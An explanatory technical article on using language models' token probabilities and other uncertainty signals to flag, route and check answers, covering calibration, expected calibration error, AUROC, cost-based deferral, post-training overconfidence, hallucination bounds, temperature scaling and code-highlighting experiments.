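# Using language models' uncertainty signals to flag, route and check their answers

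## What token probabilities measure and what calibration means

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for each token, and software that calls the model can often read these probabilities along with the text. Wrong answers tend to be as fluent as right ones, so developers have looked for ways to use the probabilities to flag answers that may be wrong. An application can then highlight doubtful words, hold an answer back for checking, ask a person, or pass the question to a larger, more expensive model.

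An uncertainty signal is any number or wording that indicates how likely a model's answer is to be correct. Token probabilities require the least extra computation, because the model already calculates them when it generates an answer. Other signals come from asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers, or from asking it to state its confidence. For every signal, it matters what is being measured and whether answers given a value like 90% are correct about 90% of the time.

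### From one token to a whole text

At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary (tens of thousands or more). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random draw from the distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Each probability is therefore conditional on all the text before it, including what the model has already written.

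*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes peaked distributions, where a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, from flat ones, where many tokens have comparable shares. Entropy measures how flat a distribution is. It is calculated by multiplying each possible token's probability by the logarithm of that probability, adding up the results and reversing the sign. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is 0 bits when one token has all the probability, 1 bit when two tokens have half each, and 2 bits when four have a quarter each.

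Providers that expose token probabilities usually return their natural logarithms, called log probabilities or "logprobs". A probability of 0.99 has a logprob of about −0.01, 0.5 has −0.69, and 0.01 has −4.6. Raising *e* to the logprob recovers the probability. Entropy is harder to recover. When *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) was written, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned logprobs for only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, so any entropy computed from them is slightly too low.

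The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 form a sequence with probability 0.684. With logprobs, the product becomes a sum, −0.105 − 0.223 − 0.051 = −0.38, which is easier for a computer to handle. The product shrinks as the text gets longer, regardless of the text's quality. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36, and two hundred give about 0.00004. Applications therefore average the logprobs, take the lowest one, or combine them otherwise, and the choice affects the results.

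These are all probabilities that a certain token comes next in a certain text, not that a statement is true or an event will happen. Toney-Wails and Wails tested this difference with prompts such as "Flip a coin". GPT-4.1 answered "heads" all ten times, with a token probability of about 1.0. Asked to roll a die, it answered "4" with a probability of 0.96, whereas a fair die lands on 4 with a probability of 0.167. Both answers were valid, since heads and 4 are possible results, but the token probabilities measured how likely the model was to produce those answers, not how likely a coin or die was to give those results. One has to measure whether token probabilities also track the chance that a factual answer is right.

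### Improbable and still correct

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that adds up a list of prices. When the model names the variable for the sum, it might give `total` a probability of 0.40, `result` 0.20, `s` 0.15 and `amount` 0.10, with the rest spread across other tokens. If the model samples `amount`, the program still works. When the variable appears again three lines later, `amount` has a probability near 1 because no other name fits. A tool that highlights every token below 0.2 would flag the harmless first use of `amount` but miss an incorrect loop boundary that the model wrote with a probability of 0.97.

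The same thing happens with ordinary words. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. As a result, "whirlpool bath" can get less probability than "puddle". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) later showed that this competition can't change which option wins if the total probability of the unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two listed options. Even then, the right option's probability understates how much probability the model gives to the right idea across all its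 wordings.

### Doubt about wording, about the question and about the facts

A low probability or a high entropy can have several causes, and an application should respond to them differently. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is writing a price and has reached "$1,". If "699" and "499" are both probable, the prices conflict and the model may well print the wrong one. After "$1,699 with", the probability may be split between "an" and "the", but that choice doesn't affect the facts. An even split between two options gives an entropy of 1 bit in both cases.

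Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that a model can also be harmlessly uncertain about what to talk about next. The words "She graduated in" could be followed by a subject or a year. Suppose a model gives "painting" a probability of 0.30, "art" 0.20, "acting" 0.10 and "1998" 0.40 (invented figures), and then writes "painting". The raw token probability is only 0.30. Their method, claim-conditioned probability, uses a separate textual entailment model to sort the alternatives. It drops "1998", which would begin a different claim, and counts "art" with "painting" as another wording of the same claim. It then divides the combined probability of "painting" and "art" by the total for the three remaining words, which gives 0.50 / 0.60, or 0.83. In the paper's example, a short biography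 of the singer Madonna, the method highlighted an incorrect number of awards, while the raw probability highlighted a correct claim.

Doubt about wording may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. Dentan and colleagues tested their correction with and without its parts, scoring each version by how well it picked out false claims (the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better). Token entropy alone scored 0.452. A measure of contradiction between the candidate tokens, without their probabilities, scored 0.404, and the best combination of the two scored 0.476. Doubt about wording does add noise, but removing it improved the score only modestly in this test.

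Doubt about what a question means is a separate kind of doubt, because knowing more about the subject doesn't settle it. Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses*, built car-buying questions for GPT-3.5 that isolated one source of doubt at a time. They asked for the cargo space of a real SUV without saying whether the rear seats were up or down, which made the question ambiguous. They asked for the cargo space of a car that doesn't exist, which the model could not know. They also asked for delivery times, which vary from day to day regardless of what anyone knows. As a control, they asked for the length of a well-documented car.

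The probability of the single answer token did not distinguish these cases, but the probabilities of the five most likely tokens distinguished them better. Ambiguous questions often produced two separate peaks, one per reading; questions about the fictional car produced a low, flat spread; delivery times produced a hump around a plausible value; and the control produced one sharp peak. This exploratory test used a handful of templates and an old model, so the shapes are suggestive at most. The type of uncertainty still matters for what an application does next. If a question is ambiguous, the application should ask the user to clarify it. If the model lacks knowledge, the application should run a search or use a better-informed model, and if the answer naturally varies, it should give a range instead of a single figure. Doubt about wording requires no action, and semantic entropy, a signal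 that counts sampled answers with the same meaning together, is designed to exclude it.

Token probabilities can't flag a falsehood that the model learned from its training text as firmly as it learned true facts, because the model puts most of its probability on the wrong answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

A signal is calibrated when its values match how often the answers are right, so 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, not of any single answer. It is also separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.7 and which is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

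The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as ten bins of equal width. For each bin, they take the absolute gap between average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. If a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 55%, of which 22 are right, the gaps are 0.15 and 0, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. ECE also treats the score as a chance of being right, but *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that a token score need not be one.

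Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its actual values. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of these bets that win, with ties counted as half. A signal with the same value for every answer therefore scores 0.5, the same as chance, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

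The two properties can come apart completely. Here are ten invented answers, five right and five wrong, with two signals for each.

| Answer | Correct? | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 99% | 50% |
| 2 | yes | 98% | 50% |
| 3 | yes | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | yes | 97% | 50% |
| 5 | yes | 96% | 50% |
| 6 | no | 95% | 50% |
| 7 | no | 94% | 50% |
| 8 | no | 93% | 50% |
| 9 | no | 92% | 50% |
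| 10 | no | 91% | 50% |
| **AUROC** | | **1.0** | **0.5** |
| **ECE** | | **0.45** | **0** |

Signal A ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but its confidence values are far too high, averaging 95% when only half the answers are right. Signal B has a perfect calibration score but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Milder versions of signal B appear in real measurements. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared signals on 842 questions, most of which small Qwen models answered wrongly. Stated confidence, the doubt a model expresses in words about its own answer, had an ECE of 0.037 after the researchers mapped the wordings to probabilities and calibrated them. Agreement among ten sampled answers had an ECE of 0.070. Stated confidence scored well because it stayed near the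 average success rate of 28%. Someone choosing by ECE alone would have picked it, even though agreement was more informative. Agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how far a signal sorts answers into groups with different success rates.

Developers can correct bad calibration afterwards if they have a few hundred answers they know to be right or wrong. They fit a curve that maps raw scores to observed frequencies, so that a raw 95% becomes, say, 80%. The curve never reverses the order of two answers, so it does little to improve discrimination. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) reports a typical result. Recalibration cut the ECE from 0.325 to 0.164, but a measure of ranking quality (the average error rate as the least confident answers are discarded first, where lower is better) only moved from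 0.079 to 0.076. The paper counts that small change as better discrimination, which seems to overstate it.

### When a check is worth its price

Calibration matters most when an application has to decide something from the value itself. Suppose a check costs *c* and always finds an error, and an error that nobody notices costs *L*. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong. Accepting the answer costs *p* × *L* on average, and checking it costs *c*. Checking is the cheaper choice when

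*p* × *L* > *c*, that is, when *p* > *c* / *L*.

With *c* = 1 and *L* = 10, the application should check any answer whose chance of error exceeds 10%. Its threshold is therefore 90% confidence, below which it checks the answer. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, trace this rule to Chow's work on the "reject option", long before language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same arithmetic for exams, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a loss of 9 points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when confidence is above 90%.

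The rule assumes that the confidence is calibrated. Suppose a model's signal is 95% on answers that are right 80% of the time, a wrong answer costs 10 and a check costs 1. The application calculates an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 per answer, which is less than the cost of a check, so it accepts them all. The real loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 per answer on average. Over a thousand such answers, it loses 2,000, when checking them all would have cost 1,000. Miscalibration is harmless when the signal and the true accuracy are on the same side of the threshold. If the signal is 99% and the true accuracy is 95%, accepting the answer is still the right decision.

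Reviewers also miss errors, so Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, adds a term *r* for the chance that an answer is still wrong after review. The expected cost of review becomes *c* + *r* × *L*, and review is worthwhile only when confidence is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. If reviewed answers remain wrong 5% of the time, the threshold in the example falls from 90% to 85%. If *r* is high enough, review is never worthwhile. Lonkar also warns that calibrated token scores don't guarantee a calibrated score for the whole document. If a form has twenty fields that are each right 99% of the time, with independent errors, the whole form is right only 82% of the time, and the cost of a mistake often depends on whether the whole form is right.

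Calibration has to be better when some errors cost more than others. Yu and colleagues studied a classifier (not a language model) that flags days when a river is too warm for salmon. In their scenario, a missed warm day costs 100, a false alarm 3 and a review 1, so the system should review a "safe" prediction at a 1% chance of error but a "warm" prediction only at 33%. They trained an estimator of the classifier's errors, which ranked those errors slightly better than plain confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But using the estimator cost more, 0.567 per day against 0.416, and sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31%. The estimator had to recognise risks around 1% after training on only 1,195 examples, and its slightly better ranking did not make up for having so little data.

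A single threshold can also fail for one group unnoticed. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), a tweet classifier with one threshold for all languages labelled 16.8% of tweets in Tigrinya, a language it had never seen, without human help. It got 37.6% of those labels right, about what guessing among three classes would give. With a threshold estimated from a few hundred Tigrinya examples, the system passed 95% of the tweets to people.

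Instead of recalibrating, one can leave the raw scores alone and use labelled examples to choose the cut-off with the lowest loss for each group. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compared the two methods on one model and found that both reduced the loss by up to 0.028 per item relative to a naive single cut-off, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. Both methods require someone to collect answers and mark them right or wrong.

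### Which uses need calibration and which need only ranking

Researchers disagree about which property of uncertainty signals deserves attention. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates signals by AUROC on the ground that their numerical scales are often off while their order is sound. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call AUROC less useful for deployment. Each position makes sense for some applications, depending on how they use the signal.

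If a system shows readers "95% confident" next to its answers, they will expect those answers to be right about 95% of the time, so the figure needs to be calibrated. But a system that only highlights the five most doubtful words in a paragraph just needs a signal that ranks the words correctly.

A threshold from the cost rule works only if the signal is calibrated; otherwise, the cut-off has to be tuned on labelled examples. A fixed budget of checks needs only a signal that ranks answers well. For the ten answers in the table, each check counts as a loss of 1 and each missed error as a loss of 10. Under the 90% threshold, using signal A means accepting every answer, for a loss of 50, while using the uninformative signal B means checking every answer, for a loss of only 10. If the reviewer instead has time for exactly five checks, signal A's ranking identifies all five errors, for a total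 loss of 5. Signal B gives no basis for choosing, so the reviewer checks five answers at random and misses half the errors on average, for a total loss of 30. Ranking is enough only while all errors are equally harmful. When they aren't, the signal's values matter again, because the reviewer should start with the check that has the largest expected saving, which is the probability of an error multiplied by the loss from missing it.

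A system may also route questions, answering with a cheap model first and deferring some to a stronger one. Deferring the fifth of questions on which the cheap model is least confident requires only a ranking. Deciding whether each question justifies the stronger model's cost requires calibrated chances of error for both models, because the stronger model can also be wrong, like Lonkar's fallible reviewer. Suppose an error costs 10 and deferral costs 1. If the small model is wrong 40% of the time on some kind of question and the large one 38%, deferral reduces the expected cost of errors by only 0.2, so it isn't worth it. If the rates are 25% and 5%, the reduction is 2, and deferral is worth it. Ranking by the small model's doubt alone would defer the first kind of question before the second, even though the large model helps less with it.

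Developers who need to know how well calibrated a model is mostly have to measure it themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did include them, and they showed that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had made calibration worse.

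## How training affects calibration

A language model's probabilities are often well calibrated on short questions after pretraining, but post-training tends to make the model overconfident. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually starting with example conversations and continuing with reinforcement learning or similar methods, which raise the probability of answers that people prefer or that pass a check.

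### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. OpenAI plotted the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D on multiple-choice questions against how often those answers were right. The base model's probabilities matched the frequencies well, but reinforcement learning made the match worse.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported good calibration for Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt, but it also depended on the question format. The models saw lettered options before choosing, so a single token stood for each answer and probability wasn't split among different wordings of it. Replacing one option with "none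 of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. The researchers also looked briefly at versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. These seemed miscalibrated at first, but temperature scaling, a simple rescaling of their scores, made them fairly well calibrated on several tests.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the comparison on six newer models using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They ran each post-trained model twice, once with a plain prompt and once in the chat format, which labels the user's text and the assistant's text. The table gives the ECE of each version.

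| Model | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

With the plain prompt, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13. The chat format added another 0.03 to the ECE, so most of the increase came from the training.

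*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) contradicts the Qwen3 rows in the table. It found that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than base models, across model sizes and with all three methods of measuring confidence. Differences in the questions, prompts or confidence measures may explain the disagreement, but developers can't assume that post-training has damaged their particular signal, or that it hasn't.

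### Why predicting text can produce calibrated answers

Pretraining only rewards a base model for predicting text, so it is not obvious why the model should be calibrated. Calibration is easiest to explain on multiple-choice questions, because the next token is the whole answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) proposes and tests an explanation for free-form answers.

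They first define confidence over meanings instead of tokens. For each question, they sample 50 answers from the model and group the ones that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group's answer matches the reference. The model is calibrated if, among questions where the largest group has a 70% share, that group is right 70% of the time.

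Now suppose the model is right only 60% of the time on those questions. Pretraining minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. The model could reduce this loss with a crude adjustment. Whenever the largest group has a 70% share, it multiplies the probability of every wording in that group by 0.64 and rescales all the probabilities to total 1, which lowers the share to 60%. If we count only the choice between the largest group and all other answers, the average loss falls from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind reduces its loss.

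The rest of the argument is less secure because it depends on two assumptions. The first is that pretraining has already made all the fixes that are easy for the model to learn, which is plausible but only partly backed by theory. The second is that the questions resemble the training text. The researchers would not expect the argument to hold for questions about common misconceptions, where much of what people write is wrong.

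How easily a model can learn a calibration fix depends on how well it can predict its own answers. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to adjust its probabilities at the first token, before the wording is set. This requires estimating, from the question alone, how its answers will be spread over the possible meanings, but it doesn't require identifying the right answer. A model can probably make this estimate for the capital of France, but not for a long calculation whose result it reaches only by working through it.

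### Reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning

The theory covers only training that minimises the prediction loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning. Rewarding right answers can destroy calibration. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and these are also the chances that each is right. If a right answer earns 1 point, the model averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points. It would average 0.6 by always giving the first answer, so training for reward pushes that answer's share towards 100%, while its chance of being right stays at 60%.

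Step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) should break calibration for another reason. It helps precisely when the model can't tell in advance what its answer will be, and calibration depends on the model being able to do so.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments with Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions, either in a single word or phrase or in a sentence. They also answered the maths problems with step-by-step reasoning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. More capable base models were no better calibrated than weaker ones, unlike in Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice tests.

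Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. The cleanest evidence comes from three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned only on example conversations were much better calibrated than a version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Fine-tuning on example conversations still minimises the prediction loss.

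Step-by-step reasoning damaged calibration on the maths problems even in base models, by making them underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always right, but its lead over the other answers was often modest. An application that treated a 55% share as a 55% chance of being right would send far too many correct answers for checking.

The researchers also tested the condition by training small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to output, straight from the question, the answers the model would end up giving. Models were well calibrated where the add-on closely matched their real distribution of answers and poorly calibrated where it didn't, which was mostly with step-by-step reasoning. The test has only 15 data points on one set of problems, but it is more direct than comparing base and post-trained models, which differ in many ways.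 Many current assistants have been through reinforcement learning and reason before they answer, so the theory offers no assurance that sampling them gives calibrated confidence.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues studied another effect of the chat format by giving post-trained models a multiple-choice question with an answer already filled in, either in the assistant's message or in the user's. They measured the models' confidence in that answer in three ways: the probability of the token "true" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct, a percentage, and a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". They did this for all four options of each question.

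On average across the six models, confidence was higher when an answer was presented as the assistant's rather than the user's. The gap was 16 percentage points for the "true" token, 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points. Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to 198% to 315% for the assistant's answers and 135% to 243% for the user's.

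Models are more overconfident about an answer in their own turn than about the same answer in a user's message, even though assistants tend to agree with users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model in effect treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. They recommend moving the answer into the user's message before asking the model for its confidence. This requires no retraining, and it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the method.

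Part of the gap may come from the wording of the prompts, since one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". The extra confidence went to right and wrong answers alike, so moving the answer should help an application that shows a percentage or compares it with a fixed threshold, but it may do little for one that only ranks answers.

### Why a calibrated model still states falsehoods

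A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate, meaning that it makes plausible but false statements. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, good calibration even forces a model to hallucinate.

The proof deliberately assumes conditions that favour the model. The training text contains no errors, each document states at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, so nobody could work out an unseen one from the others. The proof also uses a special definition of calibration, in which the statements that a model generates with a certain probability must make up about that share of naturally occurring text.

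The argument starts from how many facts the model has never seen. A classic statistical estimate, due to Good and Turing, says that if 20% of the facts in a sample appeared exactly once, then about 20% of the facts in further text will be new. A calibrated model must therefore leave about 20% of its probability for statements that were not in its training text. But it can't distinguish the unseen truths from the unseen falsehoods, and there are vastly more falsehoods, so nearly all of that 20% goes to them. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound, which holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, is

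hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of training documents. With 20% of facts seen once, a million documents, perfect calibration and a negligible ratio of facts to falsehoods, the model must hallucinate at least 19.3% of the time.

The bound doesn't cover facts that appear many times in the training data, or arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. Kalai and Vempala point out that it therefore doesn't explain invented references to published articles, since real references usually appear in many places. The bound also depends on how evenly truth and probability are spread over the unseen statements. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without the assumption about probabilities, the error term grows with the size of the training corpus until the bound guarantees nothing.

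*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the result to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". It links generating text to a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid, and shows that a base model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate on the simpler task, minus a term for miscalibration. A model can avoid such errors by looking answers up in a database and otherwise saying "I don't know", but it is then not calibrated in the proof's sense, because its output doesn't match the distribution of ordinary text.

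False statements from a calibrated model can still be detectable. A calibrated model that has no information about someone's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%. Whichever date it prints is almost certainly wrong, but the low probability makes it easy to flag. Kalai and Vempala mention that other researchers have recognised hallucinations from token probabilities, which they consider consistent with their proof. Their theorem limits what a model can write without a filter, but it doesn't establish how well a filter could work.

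### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach models to say "I don't know", but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the usual tests discourage it. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper checked give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but may still rate an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

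The paper proposes a general version of the previous section's exam with a 9-point penalty. A wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so that answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a 50% threshold and 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula). The instructions should state the threshold so that models don't have to guess how cautious to be. The paper also recommends adding these penalties to the main benchmarks, such as the coding test SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside all the tests that reward guessing.

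### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair for overconfident probabilities. It divides all of a model's scores by one number, the temperature, before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

probability of option *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where *z*ᵢ is the score of option *i* and *T* is the temperature. Suppose the scores for A, B, C and D are 4, 2, 1 and 0. With *T* = 1, which changes nothing, the probabilities are 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. With *T* = 2, the scores become 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08. A temperature below 1 has the opposite effect and sharpens the distribution.

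To find the right temperature, developers collect questions with known answers and record the model's scores for each option. For each candidate temperature, they divide the scores by it, convert the results to probabilities, and average the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. This average rises sharply when the model is confident and wrong, or when it is right but needlessly unsure. The developers keep the temperature with the lowest average and apply it to new questions. Someone who has only the options' logprobs can divide those instead, because they differ from the scores by a constant that cancels out.

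Changing the temperature doesn't change which option is most probable, so the model's preferred answer and its accuracy stay the same. It can somewhat change how questions rank by confidence, because temperature affects the top option's probability differently when there is one strong alternative than when there are three weak ones.

Temperature scaling also works for free-text answers. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fitted one temperature for each of three post-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, sampled answers at that temperature and grouped them by meaning. Scaling improved both calibration and discrimination for all seven ways of turning the groups into a confidence value. The single temperature also worked better than more flexible recalibration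 methods, including one that predicts a separate temperature for every token. Lamb and colleagues think the per-token method mostly fits filler words, which carry little of the meaning.

### Repairs on unfamiliar questions

A temperature fitted on one kind of question may be wrong for another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this on four post-trained models with multiple-choice questions. They fitted the temperature either on similar multiple-choice questions or on Alpaca, a general question-answering dataset. They also tested their own method, CALM, which retrains the model on its task while adjusting a temperature and an offset for each token in the vocabulary to raise the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions. The table shows ECE. The last column comes from a separate, smaller test set, so it is only roughly comparable.

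| Model | No repair | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM trained on Alpaca | Temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu (8B) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

A temperature fitted on questions similar to the test questions brought every model to an ECE of 0.06 or less. A temperature fitted on Alpaca left two of the four models worse calibrated than with no repair. CALM improved calibration on all four, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and Llama lost 5.8 percentage points on average across five general language tests. Results for Llama and Mistral also varied considerably between training runs. When Jin and colleagues trained CALM on similar questions instead, plain temperature scaling still gave a lower ECE on all four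 models. CALM is therefore hard to justify for anyone who can label a few hundred questions from the real application.

In a second test, which used one set of free-form factual questions for training and another for testing, CALM reduced the average calibration error from 0.085 to 0.067, although the error barely changed for two of the four models.

Another approach needs no labels, so developers can refit the temperature whenever the questions change. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a small base model as a reference and adjusts the assistant's confidence to match the base model's. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model as the reference, the ECE of GPT-4o fell from 0.21 to 0.07. On medical exam questions, the same method reduced the ECE of a Llama 3.1 model post-trained with example conversations and DPO from 0.25 to 0.05. The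 adjusted confidence can only be as well calibrated as the base model is on the questions at hand, and developers need a few labelled answers to check that.

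## Highlighting uncertain tokens in suggested code and search answers

The simplest way to use a low token probability is to colour the word and let the reader decide what to do. The application still shows the whole answer, and the probabilities don't have to be calibrated as long as the coloured words are wrong more often than the others. OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out its models, had an option to do this. Researchers have also tried highlights on translations and, in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), on medical answers.

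Two Microsoft Research experiments tested highlighting for uncertain output and got different results. Programmers correcting faulty code did not measurably benefit from highlights on improbable tokens. People comparing cars with an AI search tool chose correctly about twice as often when the tool coloured doubtful figures. Both experiments used old models (Codex and GPT-3), so the reasons for the difference matter more than the exact numbers.

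### Highlights in suggested code

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three useful but flawed programs to correct. Codex, OpenAI's coding model, had written them in June 2022 as solutions to easy exercises from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews.

Each programmer saw one program without highlights, one with every token below a probability of 0.694 highlighted, and one with highlights from an "edit model", which marked the tokens that programmers were most likely to change. The researchers randomised the order of the problems and the type of highlighting, if any, for each problem. The programmers had ten minutes per problem and could run unit tests, which check a program's output automatically, as often as they liked.

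The edit model was based on other programmers' edits. Nine programmers had already repaired the same Codex programs, six for each problem, and a token's edit probability was the share of those six who changed or deleted it. The researchers highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had edited, which came to 203 characters over the three programs. They then chose 0.694 as the cut-off for token probability only because it highlighted almost the same amount of text, 205 characters. Nobody had calibrated the cut-off to a chance of error.

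One problem, "Base 7", asks for a function that writes a number in base 7. Codex got the logic nearly right but added an extra "0" to every result. The token-probability highlights fell on `class`, `if`, `else` and `return`, which were all correct, and missed the "0". The edit model highlighted only the "0".

A token's low probability means that the model could easily have written something else, which is different from the token making the program do the wrong thing. At the start of a new line, a program can usually continue in several valid ways, so even a correct `if` or `return` may get a modest probability. Vasconcelos and colleagues saw low-probability highlights at the start of loops and classes, on comparison signs and on new variable names. In one program, the highlights missed both of Codex's errors, which were using the keyword `end`, which Python doesn't have, and giving the function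 the wrong name. In another, they marked one of the two errors, but also a comment that read "# Solution:".

| | No highlights | Low token probability | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

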